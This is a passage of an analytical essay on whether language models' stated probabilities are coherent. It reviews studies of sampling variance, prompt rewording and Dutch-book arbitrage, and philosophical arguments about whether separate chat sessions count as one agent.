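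Sampling seems to matter more for ordinary forecasts. Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, tested a forecaster that combines GPT-5.1 with news searches. They took questions from ForecastBench, a public question set, and generated linked ones, including negations, sets of outcomes where exactly one must happen, and chains in which each event implies the next. Averaging ten runs reduced errors by about 42% among probabilities that should add up to 1. It reduced ordering errors, such as giving a 5% margin of victory a higher probability than a 1% margin, by about 53%.

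We can use the 42% to estimate how much of the error was random. Averaging ten independent runs removes nine-tenths of the squared error that comes from random variation and none of the part that every run shares. If 42% is a fall in squared error, random variation accounted for about 0.42/0.9, or 47%, of the total. That would be very different from the result for GPT-OSS-120B. However, a forecaster that searches the news may find different articles from one run to the next, so some of what averaging removed may have come from differences in evidence rather than redraws.

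### Asking the questions together

Models' probabilities contradict each other much less when related questions are in the same prompt. When Andrews and Sarkar gave GPT-OSS-120B all 14 events in one prompt, the Dutch book profit dropped almost to zero, about what rounding would produce. The profit also fell when they put each event in a prompt with its complement. It rose when they paired events less usefully, mostly ones that overlapped without either containing the other.

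Filbry and colleagues made the same comparison with forecasts about politics, markets and technology. Their 30 scenarios consisted of ten pairs of an event and its negation, ten pairs of wordings for one event, and ten series of six events in which each event implies the one before it (for example, Russia controlling at least 70%, 75% or 80% of the Donbas). They tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemma-4-31B and Qwen-2.5-32B, first asking each question in a separate chat and then asking the related questions in sequence in a single chat.

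Across separate chats, the models gave inconsistent answers in more than half of the scenarios for almost every combination of model and scenario type. Some gaps were large. Gemini gave a 35% chance that China would blockade or quarantine Taiwan by September 2026 and an 88% chance that it would not. It also gave Russia a 60% chance of controlling at least 70% of the Donbas and an 80% chance of controlling at least 75%. Within a single dialogue, the share of inconsistent scenarios fell to 10% for Gemini and one in 30 for Gemma, and it also fell markedly for Qwen.

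These rates don't measure how much the models' answers vary when the prompt stays the same. Filbry and colleagues sampled the answers but describe no repeats of an identical prompt. They also counted any inconsistency as a violation, whatever its size, so a little noise is enough to produce a high rate. Suppose a model answers 0.50 or 0.60 with equal probability when asked about a strike, and 0.40 or 0.50 when asked about no strike. The averages, 0.55 and 0.45, are coherent, but half of the pairs don't add up to 1. Noise produces a violation even more easily in a series of six events, since the series contains 15 pairs and one pair in the wrong order counts as a violation.

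A few of the scenarios can also reasonably be read in different ways. One pair of questions is whether Elon Musk will "be removed" as Tesla's chief executive before 2027 and whether he will still hold the post on January 1, 2027. If he resigned voluntarily, the answer to both could be no, so a careful forecaster might assign them probabilities that sum to less than 1.

Filbry and colleagues conclude that the models can apply the rules of probability but have no lasting set of beliefs shared across separate chats. The single dialogue supports the first claim, since the model could see its earlier quote and make its next answer match. But it provides little evidence about whether the earlier quote was accurate or whether a second dialogue would start from the same number. A model could give a strike 0.60 and no strike 0.40 in one dialogue, then 0.50 and 0.50 in another. Each dialogue would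 pass the test, but a bettor could still exploit the difference between them.

As a remedy, they propose that an AI system keep an explicit record of its beliefs that carries over between conversations and that people can inspect. They leave building it to future work. It would require more than storing old prices, because the system would have to revise the whole record as evidence came in.

Yuan and colleagues trained a smaller model to read GPT-5.1's forecasts for a group of linked questions, along with the reasoning behind each, and revise them. This cut the inconsistencies by 82% to 90% and improved the Brier score by 9.3%. Without the reasoning, the score improved by only 2.7%. Adjusting the forecasts by calculation to make them coherent removed every inconsistency but improved the score by only 2.8%. So when two sessions disagree, their written reasoning seems to contain useful clues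 about which one to believe.

### One claim in two formats

*Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) compared rewording with resampling, at a temperature of 0.7, on questions with right and wrong answers. Two answers differed in correctness more often when the question was reworded between them. Five attempts were also more likely to include a correct answer, by 1.1 to 9.7 percentage points, when each used a different wording than when all used the same one. The study did not test probability forecasts, but if quoted probabilities behave the same way, a bettor who rewords the question will find a wider range of prices than one who repeats it.

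In a single-author preprint that has not been peer reviewed, Dragonevskiy measured how question format affects a model's credences. The experiment took each credence directly from the probabilities that a model assigned to the possible answer tokens, so random sampling can't explain a difference between two formats. It used statements about capitals, mountains, rivers, people's ages and invented objects, and asked about each one as a yes/no question in Russian and as a true/false question in English.

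| Model | Average profit per unit of stake | Average price difference | Statements with a profit above 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.151 | 0.30 | 25.0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.021 | 0.04 | 4.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.064 | 0.13 | 13.3% |
| SmolLM3-3B | 0.070 | 0.14 | 7.5% |

The largest Qwen model was close to perfectly coherent about capitals and ages. But it was almost certain of contradictory answers about the heights of mountains and the lengths of rivers, where a bettor's median profit from rewording or negating a claim was between 0.43 and 0.48, out of a maximum of 0.5 from two tickets.

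The formats differ in both language and layout, so the experiment doesn't show which of these changed the prices. The cross-format profits also come from an unplanned second look at the data. Dragonevskiy had decided in advance to drop the project if the median profit within a single format was below 0.05 for every model, and it was. A third format, with numbered answers in Russian, gave results so unlike the other two that Dragonevskiy left it out.

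Dragonevskiy also argues that ordinary training causes this kind of inconsistency. In the example of two authors who disagree and write in different styles, a model that has learned the text perfectly gives a claim a probability of 0.60 in one style and 0.40 in the other. Training scores each prediction only against the words that follow it in that text, so nothing in training makes the two probabilities agree. More text or a larger model would only reproduce the difference more exactly.

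This shows that good prediction of text doesn't guarantee consistent prices. The same cause may not operate in the models in the table, which were further trained to follow instructions. Dragonevskiy acknowledges that a pattern found afterwards can match a theorem without testing it. A test would have to vary how strongly style and opinion are correlated in the training text and check whether the price differences change with it.

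### Training a model against the bettor

To fix this, Dragonevskiy penalizes the model during training by the profit that the best available bettor could make from it. In a first trial with the 1.5B Qwen model, the median profit on statements and their negations was 0.003, compared with 0.331 after training without the penalty. But two of the four runs became coherent by ceasing to track the truth. A model can avoid a Dutch book this way by putting 0.5 on everything, or by becoming extremely confident in answers that agree with one another but have little to do with the facts.

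A second trial penalized the bettor's profit and also scored the model's probabilities against known facts. The average profit between formats was 0.041, compared with 0.116 without either addition, and the model answered slightly more factual questions correctly. Eight of the ten runs passed the stability test. Scoring against facts without penalizing the bettor's profit did not reduce the differences between formats. With the 7B model, one run in four collapsed again, although four further runs with different settings did not.

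Separately, most of the 7B model's credences were already close to 0 or 1 before any of this training, so its near-zero profits within a single format reflect extreme confidence at least as much as good reasoning. Zhu and Griffiths found that quotes vary least near 0 and 1, so a model could also look steady from session to session because it is overconfident.

### An experiment that would separate the causes

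Andrews and Sarkar repeated their prompts but didn't compare different wordings of an event. Filbry and colleagues varied the wording but didn't repeat the prompts, and Dragonevskiy excluded sampling. One experiment could both vary the wording and repeat the prompts, using, say, 100 questions about real events and four linked propositions for each, such as "strike", "no strike", "strike in the first half of the month" and "strike only in the second half". With five wordings of each proposition and 20 redraws of each wording, it would need 40,000 responses, about a ninth of the number that Andrews and Sarkar collected.

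Each quote is then the sum of three terms:

quote = average for the proposition + effect of the wording + effect of the redraw

The redraw variance is the variance among the 20 answers to one identical prompt. The wording variance is the variance among the five wordings' averages minus a twentieth of the redraw variance, because an average of 20 answers still contains some noise. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) and *Brittlebench* (2026) already divide variance in a similar way for other tasks.

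Repeating each wording is essential for separating the effect of wording from sampling variation. If redraws have a standard deviation of 0.05 and the wordings' true averages have one of 0.03, single answers to each wording would have a variance of 0.05² + 0.03² = 0.0034. Nearly three-quarters of that variance would come from sampling, but someone might attribute all of it to the wording. *Brittlebench* treats its estimate of the effect of prompts as an upper bound for this reason. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) found that sampling accounted for between 10% and 34% of the variance in its tests of creative idea generation, so this error is a real risk.

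Logical inconsistency needs a different measure, because arbitrage profit is not a variance and noise can only raise it on average. An experimenter would first average each proposition's 100 quotes and then look for a Dutch book against the four averages. If "strike" averages 0.59 and "no strike" averages 0.47, they sum to 1.06, and the bettor's profit of 0.03 is unlikely to be due to sampling. With the standard deviations above, using only five wordings adds about seven times as much variance to a proposition's average as the redraws do, so the experimenter should write more wordings before buying more redraws.

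The evidence must also stay the same, so a forecaster that normally searches the news should receive one fixed set of articles in every session. A second set of runs with live searches could show how much variation the searches add. People who haven't seen the model's answers should check the wordings, to catch pairs like the one about Musk. The experiment should give the same models both Andrews and Sarkar's share returns and questions like the port strike, which would show whether GPT-OSS-120B gives steady answers in general or only when it has something to count.

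## Whether sampling variance counts as incoherence

Suppose a model gives a port strike a probability of 0.60 in one session and 0.50 in the next, on the same evidence. Critics can call the model inaccurate, because the two probabilities can't both equal the true chance; unstable, because its answer changed for no reason; and incoherent, because no probability distribution gives the same event two probabilities. Critics often conflate these charges. Whether instability amounts to incoherence depends on what we take the model's credence to be.

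Random variation always costs some accuracy. Suppose the true chance is p, and the quotes have mean m and variance v. The average squared difference between a quote and the outcome (1 or 0) is then

p(1 − p) + (m − p)² + v

Even a perfect forecaster has an expected error of p(1 − p). The term (m − p)² measures how far off the quotes are on average, and v is the error added by their variation. If p and m are both 0.60 and the quotes have a standard deviation of 0.05, the variation raises the error from 0.24 to 0.2425, or about 1%. A model that quoted 0.70 every time would be stable but have a larger error, 0.25.

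Stability doesn't guarantee coherence either. A model could give 0.60 to "strike" and 0.50 to "no strike" in every session, though coherent probabilities for the two would sum to 1. *Revealed Rationality* similarly separates coherence from calibration, since a model's probabilities can match observed frequencies on many events and still be incoherent.

Zhu and Griffiths count instability as incoherence. De Finetti's theorem supports them only if the probabilities a model gives in two sessions belong to one set of betting prices, and *Revealed Rationality* accordingly applies the theorem to probabilities attributed to a single agent. Sampling variance is therefore enough to show instability, but it shows incoherence only if both probabilities are beliefs of the same agent.

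### Goldstein's argument

Goldstein argues that a language model's stated probabilities are bound to be incoherent even if its token probabilities are coherent. In his example, the answers of 30%, 40% and 30% come from a model that divides its token probability among three hypotheses, each of which is a coherent probability function. Because A and B can't both happen, each function's probabilities for A and for B add up to its probability for "A or B".

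| | Weight | A | B | A or B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | 0.4 | 30% | 40% | 70% |
| P2 | 0.3 | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| P3 | 0.3 | 20% | 10% | 30% |
| Greedy answer | | 30% | 40% | 30% |
| Weighted average | | 21% | 25% | 46% |

The greedy answers are inconsistent with each other in the way that the results of separate votes can be. P2 and P3 give different answers about A and about B, so their combined 0.6 is split, and P1's answer is the most probable on both questions with 0.4. P2 and P3 give the same answer about "A or B", so that answer is the most probable there with 0.6. On bets that pay 100 dollars, the mismatch guarantees that the model loses 40 dollars.

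The weighted averages cohere because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages. Neither the most common value nor the median has this property. The medians here are 20%, 20% and 30%, so an operator who took the median of many runs would still be open to a Dutch book.

If the model samples its answers and gets each question in a separate session, the three answers sometimes cohere by chance. All three may come from P1, with probability 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.064. Or the answers for A and B may be 10% and 20%, in either order, with 30% for "A or B". Each order has probability 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.054. The total probability of coherence is 0.172. In the other 83% of cases, a bettor who can see all three quotes before trading can make a sure profit.

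Goldstein says that sampling makes a model even less coherent than greedy selection, because the model will contradict its own earlier answers. This is only partly right in his example. A bettor who sees all three quotes makes about 20 dollars a round on average, half of what they would make against the greedy model. The direction of the error is also hard to predict, since the prices of A and B together are too high 44% of the time and too low 39%. A bettor who had to choose which tickets to buy and sell before seeing any quotes would break even on average, but would make 40 dollars every round against the greedy model.

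Sampling can't be made completely safe, though. If the quotes for A, B and "A or B" are drawn independently, the gap between the quote for "A or B" and the sum of the other two has a variance equal to the sum of the three quotes' variances. The gap can be zero every time only if all three variances are zero. In the example, it averages zero but has a standard deviation of about 25 percentage points. This result doesn't depend on where the token probabilities come from. Goldstein needs his two premises mainly to show that greedy selection fails as well.

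### Goldstein's premises

One premise, which Goldstein calls semantic coherence, is that the probability a model gives to an answer must depend on what the question means, in a way that fits its answers to related questions. For example, its probability of answering "yes" to "Is A true?" should equal its probability of answering "no" to "Is A not true?" He gives the "reversal curse" as an example of failure, in which some models trained on the sentence "Valentina Tereshkova was the first woman to travel to space" could not say who the first woman in space was.

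Many real models fail this condition, including the Qwen models whose token probabilities gave contradictory answers about the heights of mountains in Dragonevskiy's experiment. This doesn't contradict Goldstein, who claims only that an *ideally rational* model would satisfy it. For anyone who rejects that ideal, he restates his result as the conditional claim that if the token probabilities are semantically coherent, the outputs won't be.

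Goldstein tries to construct a model that gives up semantic coherence to get coherent outputs. Suppose the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.4 for A and 0.4 for B, so its greedy answer to both is "no". Semantic coherence would require a probability of 0.8 for "yes" on "A or B", so its greedy answer there would be "yes", which contradicts the other two answers. The model could instead treat A and B as primary questions and "A or B" as secondary, and give "no" a probability of 1 (or just 0.51) on the secondary question because it will answer "no" to both primary ones.

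Goldstein leaves open whether this can work across a whole language. Sorting questions into simple and complex ones isn't enough, because if exactly one of A, B and C must be true, answering "no" to A and B commits the model to C, which is as simple as they are. The repair also makes the model worse at predicting text. If people in the training text accept "A or B" 80% of the time, a model that gives "no" a probability of 1 will usually be wrong. Training typically penalizes a prediction by minus the logarithm of the probability given to the word that came next. Even giving "no" a probability of 0.51 leads to an average penalty of 1.02 bits, compared with 0.72 for the accurate 0.2. The repair works only for greedy selection. If the model samples, it will still say "yes" to A 40% of the time.

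Goldstein's other premise is that the model is uncertain enough about probabilities. For greedy selection, he says in a footnote that this requires the most likely probability function to have a weight below 0.5. The other functions must also disagree with each other on some questions but agree with each other, and not with the most likely function, on a related question, as P2 and P3 do.

He considers a model that escapes the argument by being certain of its probability claims. It might compute the weighted average in an earlier layer and then put all its token probability on "21%". He notes that people are mostly certain of their own credences, and cites a result by Samet (1997) that agents who satisfy versions of Reflection will also be certain of theirs. But he thinks training works against this certainty, because a model learns to predict text in which people make all sorts of claims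 about likelihood, and because training penalizes extreme predictions.

This reply seems too weak to support the title of *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational*. A greedy model can give coherent quotes without being certain. If a single coherent function has a weight of 0.51, its answer to every question is the most likely one, so all the model's quotes come from that function. Pressure against extreme predictions doesn't stop a model from reaching 0.51. GPT-OSS-120B, which repeated its answer to 95% of Andrews and Sarkar's questions, shows that training can concentrate probability far more than that, at least when there is something to count. Goldstein allows that a model with extreme token probabilities may be conceptually possible. His conclusion is safer for sampled answers. With a weight of 0.9 on P1 and 0.1 on P2, greedy quotes would always cohere, but sampled ones would clash 27% of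 the time.

### A quote as a noisy reading

A defender of the model can say that its credence is the average of the quotes it would give, and that each quote is a noisy reading of that credence. An imprecise thermometer can likewise show 20° and then 21° in a room whose temperature hasn't changed. On this view, the model's credences in Goldstein's example would be 21%, 25% and 46%, which are coherent and the same in every session. The quotes would still be unstable and less accurate than they could be.

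Psychologists already treat people this way. Both theories that Zhu and Griffiths consider assume that a coherent underlying probability produces people's varying judgments. In one of them, the Bayesian Sampler, the judgments are also biased towards 0.5, so their average isn't quite the credence, but the bias can be corrected if it is known. In the example with ten remembered cases, multiplying each average quote by 12, subtracting 1 and dividing by 10 recovers the underlying probabilities.

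The average of a model's quoted probabilities depends on settings unrelated to what the model believes. *On the attribution of confidence to large language models* (2024) makes this point about several ways of inferring a model's credences. The user's choice of temperature and sampling method changes how often each answer appears, and no known mechanism guarantees that these frequencies reflect the model's credences.

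A temperature of 0.5 squares each token probability and rescales the results to add up to 1. If each answer in Goldstein's example is a single token, the average quotes become 22.1% for A, 26.8% for B and 42.3% for "A or B". The quotes for A and B now add up to 48.8%, so the averages themselves are incoherent, and a bettor who chose sides in advance would make about 6.5 dollars a round. This profit rises to 40 dollars as the temperature falls to 0.

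A defender therefore has to say that sampling at temperature 1 reveals the model's real credence, perhaps because it uses the probabilities the model learned. That is a reasonable choice, but then the quotes an operator collects at another temperature may be misleading, however many there are.

Goldstein objects on different grounds, arguing that sampling is how the system chooses its output and so can't be set aside as interference with some other process. He grants that "noise" is sometimes the right word. If an organism picks the best option by its own beliefs and desires 95% of the time and picks at random otherwise, the best summary of its behaviour is that it more or less maximizes expected value. But he argues that we have a better explanation for every output of a language model, which is that the software followed the token probabilities. This explanation doesn't involve a credence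 of 21% that some disturbance overrode.

He is right that nothing in a single session has to correspond to the 21%. But a complete account of the mechanism doesn't rule out a useful description at a higher level. We can say what a thermometer measures even if we know how its circuit produces each wrong reading. It matters more whether the average explains anything the model does. It does if an operator runs the model many times and trades at the average, because the average then sets the price. Even with 25 runs for each question in Goldstein's example, though, the gap between the three averages has a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. If each session trades at its own quote, the average explains only the trades' long-run results.

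### Whether the averages of real models cohere

The defence also requires the averages to be coherent, which has to be tested on actual models. Zhu and Griffiths point out that a judge who used unbiased estimates would satisfy the laws of probability on average, however noisy each estimate was. The older models they tested did not satisfy those laws on average.

In *Latent Coherence*, Potash (2026) tested seven newer models in a way that separates unstable answers from persistently inconsistent ones. In one example, several sources report on whether a textile plant will close, and the prompt gives some of their track records. In separate calls, the model estimates the chance of closure, the chance that a particular source is careful, and the chance of closure if that source is careful and if it is careless. The correct answers satisfy the law of total probability, the same rule that gave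 the port agent its overall credence in a strike: 0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307.

Potash compared each model's direct answer with the probability implied by its other answers, and measured the gap in log-odds. Near 50%, a gap of 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points. Potash asked a subset of the questions in three wordings ("What is the probability that", "How likely is it that" and "Estimate the probability that"). Gaps that scatter around zero across wordings indicate instability, while gaps that stay on one side of zero indicate incoherence.

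| Model | Average gap | Variation between wordings | Persistent gap (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.08 (0.02 to 0.13) |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.34 | 0.00 (0.00 to 0.14) |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.27 (0.10 to 0.40) |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.50 | 0.28 (0.10 to 0.40) |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.11 (0.00 to 0.25) |

(The last two columns come from the smaller set of reworded questions and are calculated differently from the average gap, so a persistent gap can be larger than the average.)

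GLM and Gemini have equally bad average gaps. Most of GLM's gap seems to come from instability, which averaging would reduce, but Gemini is also inconsistent in a way that persists across rewordings. The mean-credence defence therefore looks plausible for GLM and Claude Opus 5.5, and poor for Gemini and DeepSeek. The intervals are wide because the estimates rest on 83 comparisons. Potash also asked each wording only once, so the effect of wording can't be separated from ordinary sampling variation.

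Potash found that the persistent gaps for Gemini and DeepSeek mostly differ from question to question, so a fixed adjustment would remove little of them. This doesn't quite rule out the Bayesian Sampler as an explanation, because its pull towards 0.5 isn't a fixed adjustment in log-odds.

Within every model, more incoherent answers were also less accurate, with correlations between 0.40 and 0.62 between the size of the gap and the error in the direct answer. Some of this is automatic, because if two estimates of the same probability are far apart, at least one must be wrong. When one wording of a question drew longer reasoning than another, its answers were no more coherent.

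### Credence in the token probabilities

In *Are Language Models Rational?*, Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) calculate a model's credence from the probabilities of its possible replies, before any reply is sampled. Suppose the prompt asks whether there will be a strike. They add up the probabilities of all the ways the model might agree, such as "yes" or "sure", and do the same for all the ways it might disagree. The credence is the agreement total divided by the sum of both totals, so evasive replies are excluded. If agreement has a probability of 0.48, disagreement 0.32 and everything else 0.20, the credence in a strike is 0.48/0.80 = 0.60.

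On this account, sampling variance is variation in the model's answers, not in its credences. The credences can still be incoherent, as some were in Dragonevskiy's experiments, because the definition doesn't guarantee that the figures for "strike" and "no strike" add up to 1.

Hofweber and colleagues also ask whether the charge of incoherence applies to a model. They argue that the standards of rationality don't apply to a model trained only to predict text, just as they don't apply to a toaster. The model's task is to match its training text, which is full of contradictions, so an incoherent model may be doing its job well. Further training that rewards truthful answers can give the model's internal states the aim of being true, and then the charge applies.

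Their reason is an argument about accuracy that James Joyce published in 1998. Suppose an agent has credences of 0.60 in "strike" and 0.50 in "no strike". Its squared errors add up to 0.41 if there is a strike and 0.61 if there isn't. Credences of 0.55 and 0.45 would give 0.405 and 0.605, which are lower and therefore more accurate in both cases. Joyce proved that incoherent credences always have an alternative that is more accurate in every case, and that coherent credences never do. An agent that aims at the truth therefore has a reason to be coherent even if nobody bets against it.

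Hofweber and colleagues don't think that standards for changing one's mind, such as conditionalization, apply to current models. They see no clear sense in which a model has evidence, and they regard retraining as something done to a model from outside. So they would agree that a model is incoherent if its token probabilities conflict, but not that it updated badly between sessions.

It isn't obvious how their definition applies to models that reason before answering. The probability of "yes" as the immediate next word may be very different from its probability after a page of reasoning, and the page is itself sampled. One could average over everything the model might write, but that would take many samples and amount to the mean-credence view again. The probabilities also depend on temperature. If "yes" has a probability of 0.60 and "no" 0.40 at a temperature of 1, lowering the temperature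 to 0.5 raises "yes" to 0.69.

Goldstein replies that token probabilities aren't beliefs, because they don't guide action as beliefs do. A person combines beliefs with desires to work out which option is best, whereas a language model's software picks a string of text by how probable it is, and desires play no part. Probabilities also combine differently from expected values. When A and B exclude each other, the probability of "A or B" is the sum of their probabilities, but its expected value is a weighted average of their values.

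Goldstein imagines a person trapped inside a model who can control only its token probabilities. The person has coherent beliefs, but the model's bets in the casino game are still incoherent, and the person's best hope may be to make the first letters of the bets spell "help". Goldstein concedes that such an inner agent is logically possible, but he claims that current evidence about internal representations doesn't show one, and that even if there were one, the outputs would lack the coherence we expect of rational action.

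If a credence has to guide action, many quotes fail the test too, since the models in *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions* often bet against their own quotes. Goldstein, who doubts that language models have beliefs and desires at all, could welcome that result. But if they have none, the quotes aren't credences either, and the charge of incoherence applies only to the prices.

### A spread of quotes as an imprecise credence

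Alternatively, the model may have no exact credence, and the spread of its quotes may show how vague its opinion is. Nobody seems to have defended this reading of redraws in print, but decision theorists have long used sets of probability functions to represent such opinions. *Revealed Rationality* describes a theory by Gilboa and Schmeidler (1989) in which an agent judges each option by the least favourable function in its set. It also suggests that some caution about unknown probabilities might be desirable in an AI system.

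In Goldstein's example, the set would contain P1, P2 and P3. All three are coherent and the set is the same in every session, so a defender of this view would deny that the model is unstable or incoherent. Any inaccuracy would come from asking for one number when the model's opinion is a range.

Some evidence supports treating the variation as vague opinion. Potash gave some questions with every probability stated and others with only verbal descriptions, such as a symptom that "usually" accompanies a fault. A range of numbers is a reasonable response to "usually", and six of the seven models varied more between wordings on the verbal questions. For Claude Opus 5.5, the variation rose from 0.07 to 0.43. But Gemini and GLM also varied by 0.40 and 0.45 on questions where the prompt contained every number they needed, so a vague opinion was not justified.

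More importantly, a redrawing model doesn't behave like an agent with a vague opinion. If a ticket pays 100 dollars when A is true, Gilboa and Schmeidler's agent would buy it at 10 dollars or less, sell it at 30 or more, and do nothing in between. At 21 dollars, that agent would refuse to trade in every session, while the redrawing model would buy in 40% of sessions and sell in 60%. An operator could use software to turn the model's spread of quotes into a price interval, but then the refusals to trade would come from the software rather than the model. At temperature 0, the spread also shrinks to a single number, even though the model has learned nothing that would make its opinion more precise.

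### Bayesian on average

*LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization* (Chlon, Khamis and colleagues, 2025) doesn't settle the matter in the models' favour, because its expectation is an average over orderings of the data in a prompt, not over redraws. The paper studied prompts that list observations whose order shouldn't matter, such as a series of 0s and 1s from the same random source. An exact Bayesian would make the same prediction however the list was shuffled, but a language model's next-token probabilities often change.

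They prove that the average extra loss from using a single ordering, compared with an exact Bayesian prediction, equals the extra loss of the prediction averaged over all orderings plus the amount by which averaging reduces the loss, which is never negative. The formula for squared error has the same structure, with sampling variance in place of order sensitivity.

After 256 observations of a series of 0s and 1s, two Qwen models were close to the Bayesian prediction, within 0.011 and 0.020 bits. The researchers had first mixed a 1% share of an even guess into the models' predictions to rule out probabilities near zero. The predictions were also closer to the Bayesian ones than to predictions based only on the frequencies so far, especially when there were few observations.

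Chlon and colleagues admit that the models aren't exact Bayesians and argue that the failure reduces accuracy only slightly. But a bettor can still exploit a model whose accuracy loss is small. Suppose the right probability is 0.55 and the model quotes 0.50 for one ordering and 0.60 for another. The average extra log loss is only about 0.007 bits, less than either Qwen model's, but a bettor who can choose the ordering can buy at 0.50 and sell at 0.60 for a certain profit of 0.10.

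## Whether separate sessions belong to one agent

The charge that a model is incoherent because it redraws its probabilities each session depends on whether its sessions count as one agent. In *Diachronic and Interpersonal Coherence*, Easwaran and Stern describe three friends discussing a planned Mars rover. The first has a credence of 0.40 that it will launch and 0.30 that it will land. The second has 0.90 for a launch and 0.60 for a landing. The third has 0.40 for a launch and 0.60 for a landing, which is incoherent because the rover can't land without launching. He shares his launch credence with the first friend and his landing credence with the second, and both of them are coherent.

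Suppose a language model gives a probability of 0.40 for a rocket's launch in one session and 0.60 for its landing in another. If one agent gave both answers, its probabilities are incoherent, because the rocket can't land unless it launches. If each session is a separate agent, each answer may belong to a different coherent set of probabilities, in which case neither agent has made a mistake.

### Two people who lose together

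Christensen (1991), in *Clever bookies and coherent beliefs*, argued against diachronic Dutch books using an example about a married couple, which Easwaran and Stern quote in full. Christensen's credence in rain is 0.25 and his wife's is 0.50. A bookmaker gives him $1 for a ticket that pays $4 if it rains, then sells her an identical ticket for $2. The bookmaker keeps $1 whatever the weather, but it isn't irrational for a husband and wife to disagree about rain.

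A diachronic Dutch book has the same structure, but involves one person at two times instead of two people. In the port example, the bettor could make the two early trades with one person and the late trade with another and still gain 0.05 in every case. Christensen concludes that if the couple's loss doesn't show that either of them is irrational, a loss spread over two days doesn't show that one person is irrational.

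This objection does not apply to ordinary Dutch books. In *Dutch-Book Arguments Depragmatized* (1996), Christensen says that a credence "sanctions" certain bets as fair, whether or not the person wants to bet. If one set of beliefs sanctions bets that together are certain to lose money, something is wrong with those beliefs. When two people place the bets, or one person places them on different days, no single set of beliefs sanctions them all.

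Skyrms (1993) replied that coherence applies to a strategy, which combines today's credences with a rule for changing them. Brad Armendt similarly argued that an agent committed to a bad rule is inconsistent even before any news arrives.

Christensen answers that if the fault is already present, the bettor should be able to exploit it today. The port agent plans to move its credence in a strike to 0.5 if the talks break down. If it thinks 0.5 would be the right credence then, it should be willing today to sell a called-off bet on a strike for 0.5. Its present conditional credence also makes it willing to buy the same bet for 0.6. The bettor can make both trades today, along with the small ticket on a breakdown, so this is an ordinary Dutch book.

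But this works only if the agent thinks its plan is reasonable. Christensen imagines that hearing of a friend's attempt to quit smoking would make him confident that the friend will succeed. Knowing that he would react this way gives him no reason to bet on the friend now.

A model's tendency to sample different answers is more like that reaction than like a plan. A session informed that another may quote 0.70 purely by chance has no reason to endorse that quote. Skyrms's reply therefore works against a session that endorses a bad rule, but it gives no reason to blame one session for another's random error.

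### Rationality at a single time

The philosopher Brian Hedden goes further than Christensen and argues that no basic requirement of rationality connects one time with another. He calls this view time-slice rationality, where a time slice is a person at a single moment. *Reasons without Humans*, Lenman's review of Hedden's book on the subject, gives the view's two central claims. The first is that every requirement of rationality concerns a single time, and the second is that your beliefs about your own attitudes at other times should count for you in the same way as your beliefs about other people's attitudes. Podgorski (2016) names Sarah Moss as another philosopher sympathetic to the project.

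The view still allows criticism of people who change their minds badly, but only for what they believe at a particular time. *If There Are No Diachronic Norms of Rationality* defines the sort of requirement Hedden rejects as one that a person could break without breaking any requirement about a single time. In *Time-slice rationality* (2015), he replaces conditionalization with a rule about which credences your present evidence supports, and Reflection with a rule of deferring to people you consider experts, who may or may not include your future self. The woman who forgets her spaghetti dinner does nothing wrong by these rules, because a year later her evidence supports a credence of about 0.1.

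For a language model, this means that assigning 0.60 in one session and 0.50 in another isn't a fault in itself, though it may be a sign of one. If the evidence supports exactly one credence in a strike, at least one session has the wrong credence. Philosophers disagree about whether evidence is ever that definite. If it can support more than one credence, 0.50 and 0.60 might both be acceptable, and the model's defender would then have to argue that choosing between them at random is acceptable too.

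Under Hedden's rule about experts, a session that quoted 0.60 and then saw another session's quote of 0.50 would presumably have to average the two and move to 0.55, because both sessions have the same weights and evidence and neither is obviously the better forecaster. Separate sessions never see each other's quotes, so the rule doesn't require either to change its own.

Critics of time-slice rationality point out that much of what we call rational takes time. In *There Are Diachronic Norms of Rationality*, Hlobil (2015) argues that there are norms for reasoning, which is a way of changing one's attitudes. Podgorski argues in *A Reply to the Synchronist* that Hedden's arguments do not count against norms for mental processes. *Time-slice rationality and filling in plans* (2017) defends a norm of filling in the details of one's partial plans. In an example from the review of *Reasons without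 Persons* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, someone who wants a degree has to choose a subject and then keep at it.

These objections seem fair for people, and perhaps for a model that contradicts itself partway through its written reasoning, but they are harder to apply across sessions. When a model arrives at a probability of 0.60 in one session and 0.50 in another, it reasons separately each time, and both pieces of reasoning could be sound by the critics' own standards.

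### How sessions differ from a person's successive selves

Easwaran and Stern take a middle position. They think that a group of people, or one person's time slices, should have coherent credences when they share something they value and can coordinate. One person's time slices usually meet both conditions, because people tend to treat their lives as a single project, and memory and intention let them act consistently over time.

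Separate sessions have no memory of each other. Easwaran and Stern compare people with serious memory problems to two mathematicians, Julia in Berkeley and Yuri in Leningrad, who are interested in the same unsolved problem in 1965. Julia is confident that a certain claim about the Fibonacci numbers would settle it, and Yuri is confident that the claim is true. Neither is confident of the answer, and the Cold War prevents them from talking. Their credences don't fit together, but Easwaran and Stern call this a tragedy rather than a failure of rationality.

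It is less clear what counts as being able to coordinate. Suppose someone drinks too much and can't remember the next morning what they learned the night before. In the morning they can do nothing about it, but the night before they could have drunk less or written a note. Easwaran and Stern distinguish whether each time slice could have made its own credences fit from whether all of them together could have, and they accept both as reasonable conceptions of rationality. A session can't look up an earlier quote that nobody has given it, so it is in the same position as the drinker the next morning. Sessions usually can't leave notes for one another either, but the operator can do it for them by storing their quotes, which suggests that the operator is to blame if they fail to coordinate.

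Sessions can also run in parallel. If a thousand customers ask about the strike at the same moment, no session comes first, so none has abandoned an earlier credence. Christensen's couple, who hold different credences at the same time, are a better comparison than a person who changes their mind.

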